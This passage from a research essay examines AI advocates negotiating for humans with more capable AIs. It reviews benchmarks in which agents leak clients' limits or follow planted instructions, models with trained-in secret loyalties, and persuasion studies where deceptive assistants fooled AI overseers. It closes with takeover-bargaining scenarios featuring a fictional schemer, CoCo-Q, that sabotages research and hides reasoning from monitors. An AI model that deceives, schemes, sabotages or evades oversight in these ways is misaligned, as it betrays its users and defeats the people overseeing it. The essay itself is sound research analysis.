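The models also gave up too easily under institutional pressure. The rival improves its offers when an agent produces relevant evidence, such as a receipt, and again when the agent escalates. But when an institution falsely claimed that its offer was final and could not be appealed, agents escalated in only 56% of cases. This tactic reduced faithful success by 9 percentage points, while instructions planted in the rival's messages reduced it by 12.

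Liu tried some remedies on one mid-sized model. A checklist of duties made no significant difference. A software guard that blocked unauthorized agreements removed nearly all of them, but it did not prevent disclosures because it did not check the agent's messages. More protective instructions reduced breaches, but they also reduced faithful success and cut the share of negotiations that ended in a deal from 59% to 26%. Limits on an advocate's agreements therefore seem easier to enforce than limits on what it discloses.

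Liu did not test the strongest models on the benchmark. None of the models had more than 120 billion parameters, and Liu switched off or limited their reasoning and ran each scenario only once. Microsoft's *SocialReasoning-Bench* tested frontier models on arranging meetings and trading in a marketplace. The models usually completed the task but often accepted poor terms for the user. Explicit instructions to act in the user's interest helped but did not solve the problem. *Loyal Agents* (2026) focuses on training instead, and argues that earlier research had not addressed how to protect both a client's gains and their secrets together under strategic pressure.

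### When the developer has other interests

Even a skilled advocate can be disloyal. In *AI loyalty*, Aguirre, Dempsey and colleagues (2020) call an AI system loyal to the degree that its design minimizes and discloses conflicts of interest and puts the user's interests first. They think such a system could be more loyal than a doctor or lawyer, since it presumably has no salary or pride of its own to protect. But the company that makes it has its own interests, which may conflict with the user's.

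An advocate's loyalty depends heavily on how that company earns its money. Aguirre and colleagues argue that a conflict of interest is likely whenever revenue depends on what the assistant does, and that the company can remove the conflict by charging for use of the assistant instead. A fixed subscription, unlike a commission, gives the company no reason to prefer one seller over another. But a company that charges a subscription and also sells goods or advertising still has a reason to favor its own interests.

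Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026), in *Designing Loyalty*, see this problem in Amazon's shopping agent, which recommends products and can also buy from competing websites. Amazon benefits if shoppers stay in its app. It could also steer them toward its advertisers, and it does not tell them how the agent weighs Amazon's products against the alternatives. Amazon therefore has a motive and an opportunity to steer shoppers, but this does not show that its agent does so.

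Disclosing the conflict would help only a little. Aguirre and colleagues expect companies to bury such notices in terms of use, or to show them so often that people stop reading them. Genasci Smith and colleagues add that the client may never see the options an agent rejected, and so cannot judge whether the conflict affected the choice.

Human agents have a legal duty of loyalty, so the benefits of their work must go to the client. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) points out that a company could violate this principle by giving its agent secret instructions that conflict with the user's. But the software cannot owe the duty. Genasci Smith and colleagues explain that American law treats software as an instrument of the person using it, and that an AI has no assets to pay damages with. They want Congress to place the duty on developers and deployers, because courts are unlikely to do so under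 existing law.

Their proposal would require companies to disclose commercial relationships that could influence the agent, and would bar them from steering users toward their own products or partners in ways that materially harm those users. Companies could use what the agent learns only to carry out the user's instructions, unless the user agrees to more. The agent would need the user's consent before taking some high-stakes actions. A bill by Senator Mark Warner, the AI AGENT Act, would also forbid agents to benefit their provider at the user's expense, but it was still a discussion draft in August 2026.

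These duties would be hard to enforce, because users rarely notice that an agent has steered them and each user loses little. Genasci Smith and colleagues therefore doubt that private lawsuits would be enough.

The four duties also fit rather poorly when the same company supplies both the advocate and the rival. The company may have no product of its own to promote, yet earn much more from the customer on the other side. It could favor that customer by having the advocate settle a little early, without breaching the client's limit. One way to look for this would be to run the same negotiation many times, changing only which company is on the other side, and compare the results.

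A developer could also deliberately hide disloyalty in an advocate. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* describes models that serve a particular person, company or state without disclosing this to users or auditors. Researchers can already train such loyalties into open-weight models so that tests of the models' outputs alone don't detect them. The open models that Kapoor and colleagues want for advocates could therefore have secret loyalties too, although outsiders can at least examine more than their outputs.

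Even a developer with no conflict of interest has to decide how far an agent's loyalty should go. In an easy case from Greenwood's *Defining ‘Loyalty’ for AI Agents*, Bob needs a dishwasher, and his loyal agent compares machines by his criteria. Aguirre and colleagues discuss a harder case from Stuart Russell. A man has accidentally agreed to dine with the secretary-general on his own wedding anniversary, and his assistant solves the problem by delaying the secretary-general's plane.

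Aguirre and colleagues answer that a truly loyal assistant would share its user's regard for other people, and that designers should also require it to give others some minimum weight. Designers need this requirement because some users have little regard for anyone else, as in the case of Bob's Advocate and the heretic. Users would then have to accept advocates that sometimes refuse them.

### A client made up of many people

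Loyalty is harder to define when the client is a population. Aguirre and colleagues accept that an AI could be loyal to a group, a nation or humanity, but think the word fits less well when the members' preferences conflict. An advocate that follows the majority may work against the others it represents.

Habermolt tries to turn many opinions into one position. The agents read one another's opinions, propose consensus statements and rank them all. The platform then chooses one using the Schulze method, a voting rule that compares statements two at a time by how many agents prefer each. Low and Duys found that this tends to select bland statements that nobody objects to.

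Low and colleagues compared this procedure with nine others on ten deliberations, using two AI judges. The judges rated how specific each statement was, from 1 (a pure principle) to 5 (a drafted policy). Habermolt's winning statements scored 2.2 with one judge and 1.5 with the other, while statements from a single model told to be specific scored 3.9 and 2.9. The judges also compared each statement with a baseline to see which better represented the individual agents. Habermolt's statements won 62% of the clear verdicts from one judge and 93% from the other, while the specific statements won 26% and 87%. The specific statements therefore represented the agents much less well according to one judge but only slightly less well according to the other, so the size of the trade-off is uncertain.

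A bland mandate gives the advocate more power. For example, if a population agrees only that a settlement should "protect people's livelihoods", the advocate must decide whether to accept an offer that provides generous incomes but no jobs. Many of its clients might consider that the most important decision.

A majority can also have preferences that a rival could exploit. Suppose that a population consists of three equal groups, which rank three possible settlements as follows:

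| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Suppose two thirds of an advocate's clients prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. A is the current proposal, and the advocate accepts any change a majority wants. A rival that prefers B can first offer C in place of A, and then B in place of C. The advocate accepts both changes and ends up with B, although two thirds of its clients prefer A to B. Ranking all three options at once would stop the rival from exploiting the order of the offers, but here it produces a three-way tie.

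People can manipulate the vote as well. Low and Duys warn that someone could send several agents into a deliberation, or have an agent exaggerate their position to pull the result their way. Limiting each person to one agent would prevent extra agents but not exaggeration.

A large group of clients also has trouble keeping secrets. Every agent in a Habermolt deliberation can read all the opinions, which helps the agents look for common ground. If a population debated its worst acceptable terms this openly, the rival could probably learn them too, and in Liu's benchmark that information was enough to erase the careful agent's entire gain. A small committee could set the limit in private, as trade unions and governments often do, but then most clients couldn't check whether the advocate had respected it.

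Knowing what people want does not give an advocate the right to bind them. Low and Duys acknowledge that predicting someone's preference is very different from having a mandate, and that predicting a vote does little to make the result legitimate. This would matter greatly for an advocate for humanity, since it could interview only some people and would have to guess what the rest want.

Even the people it did interview might reject the settlement. Deliberation is supposed to change people's opinions as well as tally them, but on Habermolt the agents do most of the deliberating while their users are away. Clients who have not heard the arguments that led to a compromise may see only what their advocate gave up.

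## Whether arguments can change what a more capable AI does

An advocate that knows what its client wants will probably try argument first, because arguing doesn't require something to trade or a way to enforce a deal. An argument can change what the more capable AI believes about the facts, what it thinks will serve its goals, or the goals themselves.

Suppose a more capable AI wants as much computing power as possible and plans to cool a new data center with the river that supplies a town. The advocate could correct a factual error by pointing out that the river nearly runs dry every August. It could make an instrumental argument that a site on the coast would offer cheaper cooling and avoid conflict with the town. It could also argue that the more capable AI ought to care whether the townspeople have water, which would mean asking it to adopt a new goal.

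A far more capable AI will usually know more than the advocate about rivers and cooling. Its advantage in ethics is less obvious, but there are well-known theoretical reasons to expect that a moral argument won't change what it does.

### Moral arguments and the rival's goals

Nick Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis* holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, meaning a goal a system pursues for its own sake. The usual illustration is a "paperclip maximizer", an extremely capable AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It could understand human ethics perfectly and predict every moral objection to its plans without being moved by them, much as an atheist scholar can master religious law without feeling bound by it.

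The thesis concerns which minds are possible, so an advocate can't use it to estimate how likely the more capable AI is to have such a mind. Some philosophers reject the thesis because they think a sufficiently rational being would recognize moral truths and act on them. Chakrabarti (2025) appeals to this possibility in an open letter asking future AIs to spare humanity, and suggests that science or mathematics might reveal a universal morality. That would help only if such a morality exists, it favors human survival, and the AI that discovers it cares about it.

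A rival able to adopt new goals would still have a reason not to. Steve Omohundro made this argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), and Bostrom later developed it. An AI has to judge any change to its goals by the goals it has now. If a paperclip maximizer came to value human welfare, it would make fewer paperclips, so by its current goal the change would be a mistake. Omohundro gives the example of a book-loving agent that an arsonist alters to enjoy burning books, so that it would destroy what it once wanted to protect. On this view, a rival would treat a moral argument that might change its goals as a threat, and could stop listening.

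The argument has exceptions. For example, an AI might change its goals so that others will trust it. But it would do so because the change serves its existing goals, so the advocate would still have to rely on instrumental arguments.

Omohundro's argument also assumes that the AI has definite goals and can compare them with the alternatives. Language models acquire their dispositions from human writing and further training, and they may have no single settled goal. They could have conflicting values, as people do. If so, a moral argument would only have to persuade the rival to give more weight to something it already cares about, rather than adopt a new goal.

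Experiments show that current models change their moral positions in conversation. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) paired models from different families and had them discuss 30 moral dilemmas and 30 requests that raised safety concerns. They asked each model for its position before and after the discussion. They also gave it a task in which its choice of action implied a position.

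After a debate in which each side tried to convince the other, GPT-5 changed its stated position in 54.7% of cases and its actions in 40.6%. When only the other model tried to persuade, over ten rounds, GPT-5 changed its stated position in up to 72.7% of cases, depending on the technique. Claude Sonnet 4 changed its stated position in only 24.9% of the debates but its actions in 40.0%. An advocate therefore cannot rely on a rival's stated position to tell whether its actions have changed. Stated positions mostly changed early in the conversation, while changes in action kept increasing as it went on.

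Models of the same generation can differ greatly in how readily they change their verdicts in debate. *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) reports debates over 1,000 everyday dilemmas from an online forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. When GPT-4.1 debated Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4.1 changed its first verdict in six cases, while Gemini changed its verdict in 41.2% of cases. When Gemini debated Claude 3.7 Sonnet, each changed its verdict in about a third of cases.

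These results are evidence that arguments can change the opinions of models trained on human text. They are much weaker evidence about goals, since the models lost nothing by changing their minds about a stranger's dilemma. A more capable AI that would have to give up a river or a planet might be much harder to persuade.

Movable values would also pose a risk to the client, because if one advocate can persuade a rival to spare the river, someone else can persuade it not to. The chance to persuade it may also be temporary. If a system becomes more consistent as it grows more capable, it might settle on some of its values and then protect them in the way Omohundro describes. A moral argument would probably be most likely to work before that happens, though nobody has shown that AI systems develop this way.

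### Arguments from the rival's own interests

An instrumental argument avoids the problem of goal preservation because it doesn't try to change the more capable AI's goals. Several writers have published appeals to future AIs that rely mainly on such arguments. Turchin (2021) offers around 40 of them in *Message to Any Future AI* and hopes to persuade even a paperclip maximizer that it will do better by keeping people alive. Chakrabarti revised a 2023 letter by four other writers to try to make its case less human-centered. Most of the serious arguments in these texts concern option value, possible simulators, or later encounters with other powerful beings.

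According to the option value argument, an AI should wait before exterminating humanity because it could still do so later but could not easily undo it. A young AI will learn a great deal, and may discover a use for people that it cannot yet foresee.

However, an AI could wait without keeping people alive. Turchin calculates that a few milligrams of advanced computing material could store the information about humans, and he asks an AI determined to kill everyone to freeze or scan people's brains first. This weakens his own argument, because an AI with good enough records could destroy humanity and keep most of the value of waiting. Chakrabarti replies that bringing humanity back would probably take a lot of resources, and that the revived humans would be much less willing to trust the AI. The value of waiting also falls as the AI learns more, and could reach zero once the AI is sure that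 people are useless to it.

The simulation argument is that the AI cannot be certain its world is real. Somebody may be running a simulation to see how it treats humans, and may switch it off if it kills them. Turchin credits the most explicit version to Rolf Nelson, who in 2007 publicly promised that if people ever built a friendly AI, it would simulate the hostile AIs that might have arisen instead and turn off any that destroyed their simulated humanity. A hostile AI that knew of the promise would have to wonder whether it was one of the simulated AIs. Turchin thinks the argument's weak point is that the AI may not believe that anyone will build a friendly AI, or that a friendly AI could simulate its hostile counterparts. Being switched off may also matter little to a paperclip maximizer that cares only about real paperclips, so the simulators might have to offer it some in the real world.

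The third argument concerns other powerful beings, such as aliens or AIs built by other people. They may judge the AI by how it treated its creators, and refuse to cooperate with it if it exterminated them. Chakrabarti adds that the AI may later create agents itself, some of them too far away to control. Sparing humanity would help establish a norm that agents do not destroy their makers, which might later protect the AI. He also suggests that the AI's choice could be evidence of what similar AIs elsewhere will do, though an AI that considers only the consequences it causes would ignore this evidence.

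All these arguments have the same form. Let *p* be the probability, in the rival's estimate, that sparing humans will bring it some benefit, *B* the size of that benefit, and *C* the cost of sparing them. The rival should then preserve humans if

*p* × *B* > *C*

Turchin's case depends mainly on *C* being very small. He assumes ten tons of material for each person's living space, or about 100 billion tons for everyone. The Earth weighs about 60 billion times as much and makes up roughly half of the easily reached solid matter in the inner solar system. A space habitat for all humanity would therefore need less than one part in 100 billion of that matter. Turchin asks for more than this, a millionth of the AI's resources, which he thinks would be enough for a very good future.

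The table shows how large *p* must be if the benefit is worth 10% of the rival's resources, an invented figure. For simplicity, it counts the easily reached matter as all of the rival's resources.

| What the rival preserves | Cost as a share of resources | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone, in a space habitat | 1 in 100 billion | 1 in 10 billion |
| Everyone, with a millionth of all resources | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 100,000 |
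| The whole Earth, untouched | About half | No probability is high enough |

The argument therefore supports saving people far more strongly than saving the Earth. Turchin acknowledges that the AI may destroy the planet if it is in a hurry to build on a large scale. He still recommends preserving the Earth, because asteroids may be easier to mine and the Earth may be a unique source of information. The Earth's share of the total would also shrink as the AI spread to other stars. But an AI that accepts the inequality has no reason to choose a generous option over one that uses fewer resources. It could use a few thousand tons of material to keep a small group of people alive in conditions they would hate.

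Sparing humans may also expose the more capable AI to a much larger loss than the materials for their habitat. Suppose there is one chance in 10,000 that surviving humans would build a competing AI that takes half of its resources. The expected loss is one part in 20,000, which is five million times the loss from the habitat's materials. With *B* still at 10%, *p* would have to exceed one in 2,000. Turchin includes this danger in his own equation and answers that an AI can make itself invulnerable without killing anyone, while an attempt at mass murder would provoke people to turn it off. This answer is fairly convincing for an AI that still depends on people or one that no longer has anything to fear from them. It is less so for an AI between those stages, which might be strong enough to attack people but still have reason to fear them.

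### Two objections to the appeals

A more capable rival would probably know these arguments already. Turchin acknowledges that a superintelligence could reach all his conclusions without reading his work, and Chakrabarti tells his AI reader that it is probably familiar with the arguments and able to refute them. If the rival has correctly estimated *p*, *B* and *C*, restating the inequality should not change its decision.

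Turchin answers that he is writing mainly for a "Young AI", one that has begun to improve itself but is not yet superintelligent. Such an AI might make an irreversible decision before it had thought of every reason against it, so it matters which ideas it encounters first. He guesses that his message, or a more sophisticated one, has around a 1% chance of making an unsafe AI safer, and he says that other safety work is needed. Chakrabarti also hopes that the letter will enter the training data of future systems. If it influenced them that way, it would help form their values, which is different from persuading a rival AI that already has values.

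The other objection is that unknown observers might reward the opposite conduct. Simulators could be looking for the most ruthless AI, and aliens might dislike humans or admire efficiency. Let *q* be the probability that sparing humans will bring some penalty, and *L* the size of the resulting loss. The condition becomes

*p* × *B* − *q* × *L* > *C*

Suppose that *B* and *L* are both 10% of the rival's resources, *p* is 0.0010 and *q* is 0.0009. The rival then expects to gain one part in 100,000 of its resources by sparing humans, which is a million times as much as the habitat's materials. If the two probabilities are swapped, it expects to lose the same amount. The argument looked so strong because keeping people alive takes few resources, but that now hardly matters. Whether the rival should expect to gain by sparing humans depends almost entirely on whether *p* or *q* is larger, and there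 is very little evidence about that.

Turchin replies that the two sides are not symmetrical, because the AI can always kill people later. That is a good reason to wait if the AI expects to learn more about its observers, but it does not help with an observer who is judging the AI now. There is some reason to expect *p* to be larger for simulators, since AI developers already test their systems for dangerous behavior and it is hard to see why they would want to reward it. Nothing comparable is known about aliens. An AI that gives up one part in 100 billion of its resources has hardly proved that it is trustworthy, which also weakens the argument from later encounters.

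A rival AI might also ignore all bets on tiny probabilities, as many people do with Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance of God's existence makes belief worthwhile. If it didn't, anyone could control it by promising an enormous reward. Turchin answers that the probability of living in a simulation is not tiny and may well exceed 50%. But the inequality depends on the probability of living in a simulation whose operators reward kindness to humans, which could be far lower than the probability of living in any simulation at all.

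### What an advocate could add to a written appeal

A reader of the 2017 version of Turchin's *Message to Any Future AI* objected that the AI should give little weight to human arguments against extermination, because humans want to survive and would make those arguments whether or not they were true. Turchin answered that some statements are useful to the AI despite the speaker's bias. His example was his own commitment to ask any future benevolent AI to simulate hostile ones. An AI could not work out by thought alone that somebody had made this commitment.

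His reply suggests that the most useful thing an advocate could contribute is facts known only to the people it represents. A superior intelligence may be able to derive every argument, but it would still have to learn these facts from someone. In the example of the competing AI, the danger from humans was by far the largest cost of sparing them. Evidence that the advocate's clients had no such project and no wish to start one could enormously lower the rival's estimate of *C*, probably much more than an eloquent account of option value would.

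The rival would need a reason to believe the evidence, and disclosing it might harm the client. An advocate that shows its clients are harmless also shows that the rival can safely ignore them. Liu's negotiating agents had the same problem with confidential limits, but it would be more serious here because the client could not take the information back.

An advocate can also answer questions, ask what the rival objects to, and respond to that. Turchin had to guess his reader's doubts, and tried to cover them with about 40 arguments of very uneven quality. A rival that rejects an argument about aliens may then take the one about irreversibility less seriously. An advocate could drop the simulation argument if the rival ignores small probabilities, or emphasize cooperation if the rival is already competing with other AIs.

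Some evidence suggests that exchanges persuade AI systems more than fixed texts do. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025), models that could adapt their strategy during an exchange gained disproportionate persuasive power. Geng and colleagues also had models read up to 80,000 words on political subjects. GPT-5 changed its stated position in 13.5% of cases after reading, compared with 54.7% after debating. The comparison is rough because the reading and the debates concerned different questions. The difference was also much smaller for Claude Sonnet 4, which changed its position in 18.4% of cases after reading and 24.9% after debating.

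An advocate that can adapt also has more chances to bluff. Turchin's text ends with a list of claims, including that he is the simulators' messenger and that he knows how to create miracles. He says that at least one of the claims is true, and that he makes them to keep other people from manipulating future AIs with similar ones. A capable reader would presumably recognize the bluff and trust the rest of the message less. That loss of trust would do much more damage to an advocate whose main asset is information that the rival cannot get elsewhere.

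### Experiments on persuasion between AI systems

No experiment has tested an advocate against a rival far beyond human ability, but researchers have measured how well weaker and stronger language models persuade one another. In *Reasoning or Rambling?*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) had seven models try to persuade each other in pairs, some with step-by-step reasoning switched on or off. On factual questions, the persuader argued for a wrong answer after the listener had given the right one. On debatable claims, it argued for a position different from the listener's.

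Weaker listeners were persuaded more often, while the strength of the persuader made little difference. Listeners that reasoned before answering were also harder to mislead on factual questions, by an average of 3.4 percentage points when the persuader hid its own reasoning and 10.4 points when it included that reasoning. An advocate's own weakness may therefore matter little when it argues with a stronger rival, but the rival's strength may make it much harder to persuade.

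Other experiments suggest that the persuader's ability matters more than Zhao and colleagues found. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* tested models of various sizes as persuaders of the same small model, Llama 3.1 8B, and found the larger ones more persuasive. *Persuade Me if You Can* (Bozdag, Mehri and colleagues, 2025) tested models from 2023 and 2024 on 961 debatable claims and 817 false answers to factual questions, with the listener rating its agreement on a five-point scale as the conversation went on. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B were about equally persuasive, and both were 30% more effective than the smaller Claude 3 Haiku. These results may differ from Zhao and colleagues' because of the tasks, since a simple factual question leaves little room for skilled persuasion.

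A model's ability to persuade also poorly predicts how well it resists persuasion. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B were equally persuasive, but GPT-4o was over 50% more resistant to false claims. *Moral Persuasion in Large Language Models* (2024) compared eight models on ambiguous moral choices and found that they differed much more in how easily they were persuaded than in how persuasive they were. In *Persuasiveness and Bias in LLM* (2025), some models resisted nearly every persuader, and pairs that influenced each other equally were very rare. An advocate would therefore need to know how persuadable its particular rival is, because a general measure of capability would be a poor guide to whether argument could work.

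Even strong models can be argued out of correct answers. *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025) tested nine models with three rounds of misleading arguments about difficult multiple-choice questions. The best of them, GPT-4o, kept its correct answer in only 27.32% of cases. The first round had the most effect. Similarly, most of the persuasion in Bozdag and colleagues' conversations happened in the first two turns. GPT-4o is now an old model, and newer ones may do better.

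Resisting persuasion was the right response when a persuader in these tests argued for something false, but an honest advocate needs to know whether a stronger listener is also harder to convince of something true. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) provides some evidence that it may not be. In its experiments, models acted as legal decision-makers and heard arguments from both sides, and larger and reasoning models did not show their usual tendency to resist persuasion. The paper's proposed explanation is that a model must be able to compare two arguments before the better one can sway it, and a weak model finds both about equally convincing. If that is right, a capable rival would be easier to persuade with a strong argument than with a weak one. This is still a hypothesis, and the models had no stake in the cases they decided.

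Some of the persuasion in these experiments may have little to do with argument. In one test, Zhao and colleagues' persuaders succeeded in 46.3% of cases when they gave only their answer and supporting message, and in 65.8% when they also included their reasoning. Replacing the reasoning with random text of the same length produced almost the same result, 61.6%, and replacing it with repetitions of the conclusion produced 70.9%. Content still mattered somewhat, because using another model's reasoning on the same question reduced success to 32.4%. An advocate could exploit this weakness in today's models but would be unwise to expect it in a far more capable one.

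*Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to an advocate's situation. Two AI assistants had to arrange a meeting for users who preferred different times. An assistant scored 1 for its user's preferred time, 0.5 for an acceptable one, and 0 for a bad one or no meeting. When the researchers told one assistant to negotiate fairly, it got its user's preferred time in 2.7% of runs. When they told it to persuade the other assistant, it got that time in 36.3% of runs, but another 34.9% ended without a meeting, so its average score hardly changed.

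Most of the failures involved Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the listener. It tended to offer a compromise, which the persuading assistant turned down. Persuasion lowered the score in five of six pairings with this listener, but raised it in seven of twelve with two other models. The persuading assistants often lost a reasonable offer by continuing to argue, which is a serious fault in an advocate whose client would be badly off without a deal.

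Assistants told to deceive did much better, getting the preferred time in 69.7% of runs, and only 13.4% of runs ended without a meeting. In separate tests with AI overseers, every model won approvals that the overseer would otherwise have refused, though more than half of the supposedly honest persuasion attempts contained a false claim.

These results suggest that new information, true or false, influences current models more than argument does, at least when the models cannot check it. A more capable AI would presumably learn to distrust claims it cannot verify. That would be a problem for an honest advocate, because its most valuable information is about its clients' private plans and intentions, which are very hard to verify.

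## What an advocate could offer in a bargain

A rival that no argument can persuade may still accept a deal that leaves it better off than no deal would. Bargaining theory gives a rough idea of how much the advocate's client could expect to gain. The client can usually expect little from a much stronger rival, though the amount depends heavily on what each side wants.

### How two sides would divide the gains

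In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed a rule for what two rational parties would agree on. Let *d*ᵣ and *d*ₕ be what the rival and the humans have at the disagreement point, and let *x*ᵣ and *x*ₕ be what they would have under some agreement. The *Nash bargaining solution* is the agreement that makes this product as large as possible:

(*x*ᵣ − *d*ᵣ) × (*x*ₕ − *d*ₕ)

Each factor is one side's gain over having no deal. If one side took the whole gain, the other side's factor would be zero, making the product zero, so the rule always leaves something for both.

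Nash derived the rule from four conditions. The parties never pass up a change that would help one of them without hurting the other. If their positions are identical, they gain equally. Removing an option they would not have chosen does not change the outcome, and neither does changing the units in which each side measures its satisfaction. The last condition is useful here because nobody knows how to compare an AI's satisfaction with a human's.

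If the two sides are dividing a fixed quantity and value every unit of it equally, the rule gives each side what it would have had without a deal, plus half the surplus. If the surplus is *S* and one side gains *g*, the product of the two gains is *g*(*S* − *g*), which is largest when *g* is half of *S*.

Suppose, using invented figures, that humans and a misaligned AI can either divide resources worth 100 or fight over them. The AI wins a fight with probability *p*, the winner takes everything, and each side loses *c* by fighting. Without a deal, the AI can expect 100*p* − *c* and the humans 100(1 − *p*) − *c*. The total is 100 − 2*c*, so an agreement saves 2*c*. The table compares a fairly close contest with one in which the AI is far stronger and can win with small losses.

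| | Fairly close contest | Very unequal contest |
|---|---|---|
| AI's chance of winning | 70% | 99% |
| Cost of conflict to each side | 10 | 0.5 |
| AI's disagreement point | 60 | 98.5 |
| Humans' disagreement point | 20 | 0.5 |
| Surplus | 20 | 1 |
| Nash solution (AI, humans) | 70, 30 | 99, 1 |
| What humans could get in any deal | 20 to 40 | 0.5 to 1.5 |

The essay *The puzzle of war* gives a similar example with two human states. The prize is 10 million gold pieces, the stronger side has a 60% chance of winning, and each side expects to spend 2 million. Both prefer peace if the stronger side gets at least 4 million and the weaker side at least 2 million.

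The advocate's skill affects only how the two sides divide the surplus. In the close contest, the best possible advocate gets its client 20 more than the worst deal worth accepting. In the unequal contest the difference is 1, and even an advocate that captured the entire surplus would get its client only 1.5, far less than the 20 that humans could expect from fighting in the close contest. Still, 1.5 is three times the 0.5 from the worst acceptable deal, and that could be important for a client with so little.

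Humans could gain more by improving their disagreement point before the talks begin. If the two sides' costs of conflict differ, the Nash solution gives humans 100(1 − *p*) plus half the amount by which the AI's cost exceeds theirs. In the close contest, humans who reduced their cost from 10 to 2 would get 34 instead of 30. In the unequal contest, security measures that lowered the AI's chance of winning from 99% to 95% would raise the humans' share from 1 to 5, which is more than any negotiator could achieve at the original odds.

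### When one side needs only a little

The example assumes that the hundredth unit is worth as much as the first, but for most people it would be worth less. If the 100 units stand for all the easily reached matter in the inner solar system, one unit would be far more than Turchin's space habitat for everyone alive would need. A settlement of 99 to 1 could then be good for the people who receive the one unit, though anyone who cares about what happens to the other 99 would still find it terrible.

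Modest needs also weaken a bargaining position. Suppose that humans in the unequal contest care only about surviving, which takes 0.01 units, and have a 1% chance of surviving without a deal. The Nash solution now gives them 0.01 and the AI 99.99. This guarantees their survival, but it is a hundredth of their earlier share because they have no reason to hold out for more. An advocate would therefore want to hide from the rival how little its client needs, just as Liu's agents were supposed to keep their clients' limits secret.

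The result changes far more if the AI is the one that needs little. Suppose it still has a 99% chance of winning but values only the first 10 units. Fighting gives it a 99% chance of getting all 10, which is worth as much to it as a guaranteed 9.9 units. If humans value every unit, the Nash solution gives the AI 10 and the humans 90 (ignoring the costs of conflict). But no division could satisfy an AI that cared only about complete control.

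*Making deals with early schemers* (2025), a proposal from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, lists several kinds of AI that might be easy to satisfy. An AI might want modest well-being of its own, or care about a cause such as animal welfare. It might want paperclips, but not want a trillion of them a trillion times as much as one. It might also dislike taking things by force. These are guesses about systems that nobody has examined, and an AI that wanted little would have a motive to pretend it wanted a lot.

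### What people have that a rival might want

Offering an AI something it could seize by force only saves it the losses and risk of a fight. Things it cannot get by force are more useful in a bargain because they add to the surplus. Suppose that willing cooperation from humans in the unequal contest would create 2 extra units. The total would rise to 102 and the surplus from 1 to 3, and the Nash solution would give the AI 100 and the humans 2. Finding this extra value would double what the humans get, so an advocate should probably put more effort into looking for it than into haggling.

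Resources are the most obvious thing to offer, because an AI that its developer still controls cannot easily obtain its own money, energy or computing power. In Redwood's proposal, the AI could use its payment to run copies of itself or to spend computing time working out what it really values. A dominant AI would not need to bargain for these resources.

People could also promise an AI that it will continue to exist. A developer that discovers a misaligned model will normally retrain or withdraw it, but keeping a copy of the original costs very little. The promise would appeal most to an AI that values its own survival. For an AI that cares only about paperclips, its value would depend on whether anyone would run the copy, and for what purpose.

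Human labor is valuable to an AI as long as the AI depends on people to maintain power stations, chip factories and data centers. An AI that killed those workers before it had robots to replace them could destroy itself. The same workers could strike or sabotage the equipment, so their labor gives humans some power to harm the AI as well as something to sell. Humans would lose both as machines took over the work.

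An advocate could offer information that people have and the AI may not, such as what its developers have discovered about it and how they plan to respond. Such information is hard to trade, because the AI cannot judge it without seeing it and has no reason to give anything in return after seeing it. The advocate might be able to release the information in stages and get something in return for each.

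People who have little to give an AI now could offer it a share of what they will have later. They would owe nothing if humans lost control, so the AI would have a stake in humans keeping it. The offer is valuable to the AI only if it expects humans to keep control and trusts them to keep their promise, and earning that trust is a separate problem. An AI that could easily defeat humanity would have little interest in a promise that depends on humans staying in control.

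### Deals with AIs too weak to take over

Nearly everything on this list is worth more to a weak AI than to a strong one. Redwood Research starts from this premise in its proposal and considers "early" schemers. A *schemer* is a misaligned AI that hides its real goals and acts strategically to advance them. Early schemers have no more than about a 1% chance of gaining significant control over the future, either directly or through a successor that shares their goals.

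The proposal begins with a fictional AI called CoCo-Q, which has automated software engineering at a leading company by March 2028. It would like to seize power but knows it would fail. It mostly does its job, while quietly sabotaging research that might reveal its misalignment. In December the company deploys CoCo-R, a more capable misaligned model that can do all the work of AI research, and this eventually leads to an AI takeover. CoCo-Q gains nothing from the takeover, and nobody ever learns what it knew.

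Under a deal, CoCo-Q would stop the sabotage and demonstrate that it is misaligned, for example by showing that it can reason in ways its monitors don't notice. It would also report security holes, reveal any signals its copies use to collude, and give honest research advice. In return, the company would donate money to a foundation, earmarked for CoCo-Q's interests. Once people had confirmed part of its help, CoCo-Q could spend some of the money on anything harmless. The foundation would invest most of the money until the world was stable and better tools could establish whether CoCo-Q had kept its side of the deal.

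CoCo-Q might accept because its alternatives are poor. It could help CoCo-R take over and hope that CoCo-R shares its goals, but that wouldn't help an AI that cares about itself, and developers could make shared goals less likely by changing the training data. It could hope that CoCo-R will reward it, but the two cannot agree on terms before CoCo-R exists. Or it could secretly shape CoCo-R's goals during training, but it would have little feedback, and its own developers had failed to shape its goals.

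The first of these alternatives may be better than Redwood suggests. Training has already produced CoCo-Q's goals once, so a similar process may well produce them again. CoCo-Q would have to weigh that chance against an offer from people it can talk to.

Suppose, using invented figures, that without a deal humans have a 60% chance of keeping control of resources worth 100, CoCo-R has a 39% chance of taking over, and CoCo-Q's goals have a 1% chance of prevailing. CoCo-Q's help would raise the humans' chance to 70%. If humans promise it 5% of the resources they end up with, their expected share rises from 60 to 66.5, and CoCo-Q's rises from 1 to 3.5. Any promise between about 1.4% and 14% leaves both sides better off. CoCo-Q would value the promise less if it doubted that humans would keep it.

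The opportunity doesn't last, because an AI would want more as its chance of taking over grew. By the same arithmetic, if CoCo-Q had a 30% chance, it would want at least 30% of everything, even if its help made humans completely safe. Redwood guesses that a misaligned AI's chances rise drastically once it can fully automate AI research, because it would probably also be good at planning a takeover and because people would lose much of their oversight as AIs grew more powerful. At that point, an easily satisfied AI might still accept a small share, but one that always wants more would probably ignore the offer.

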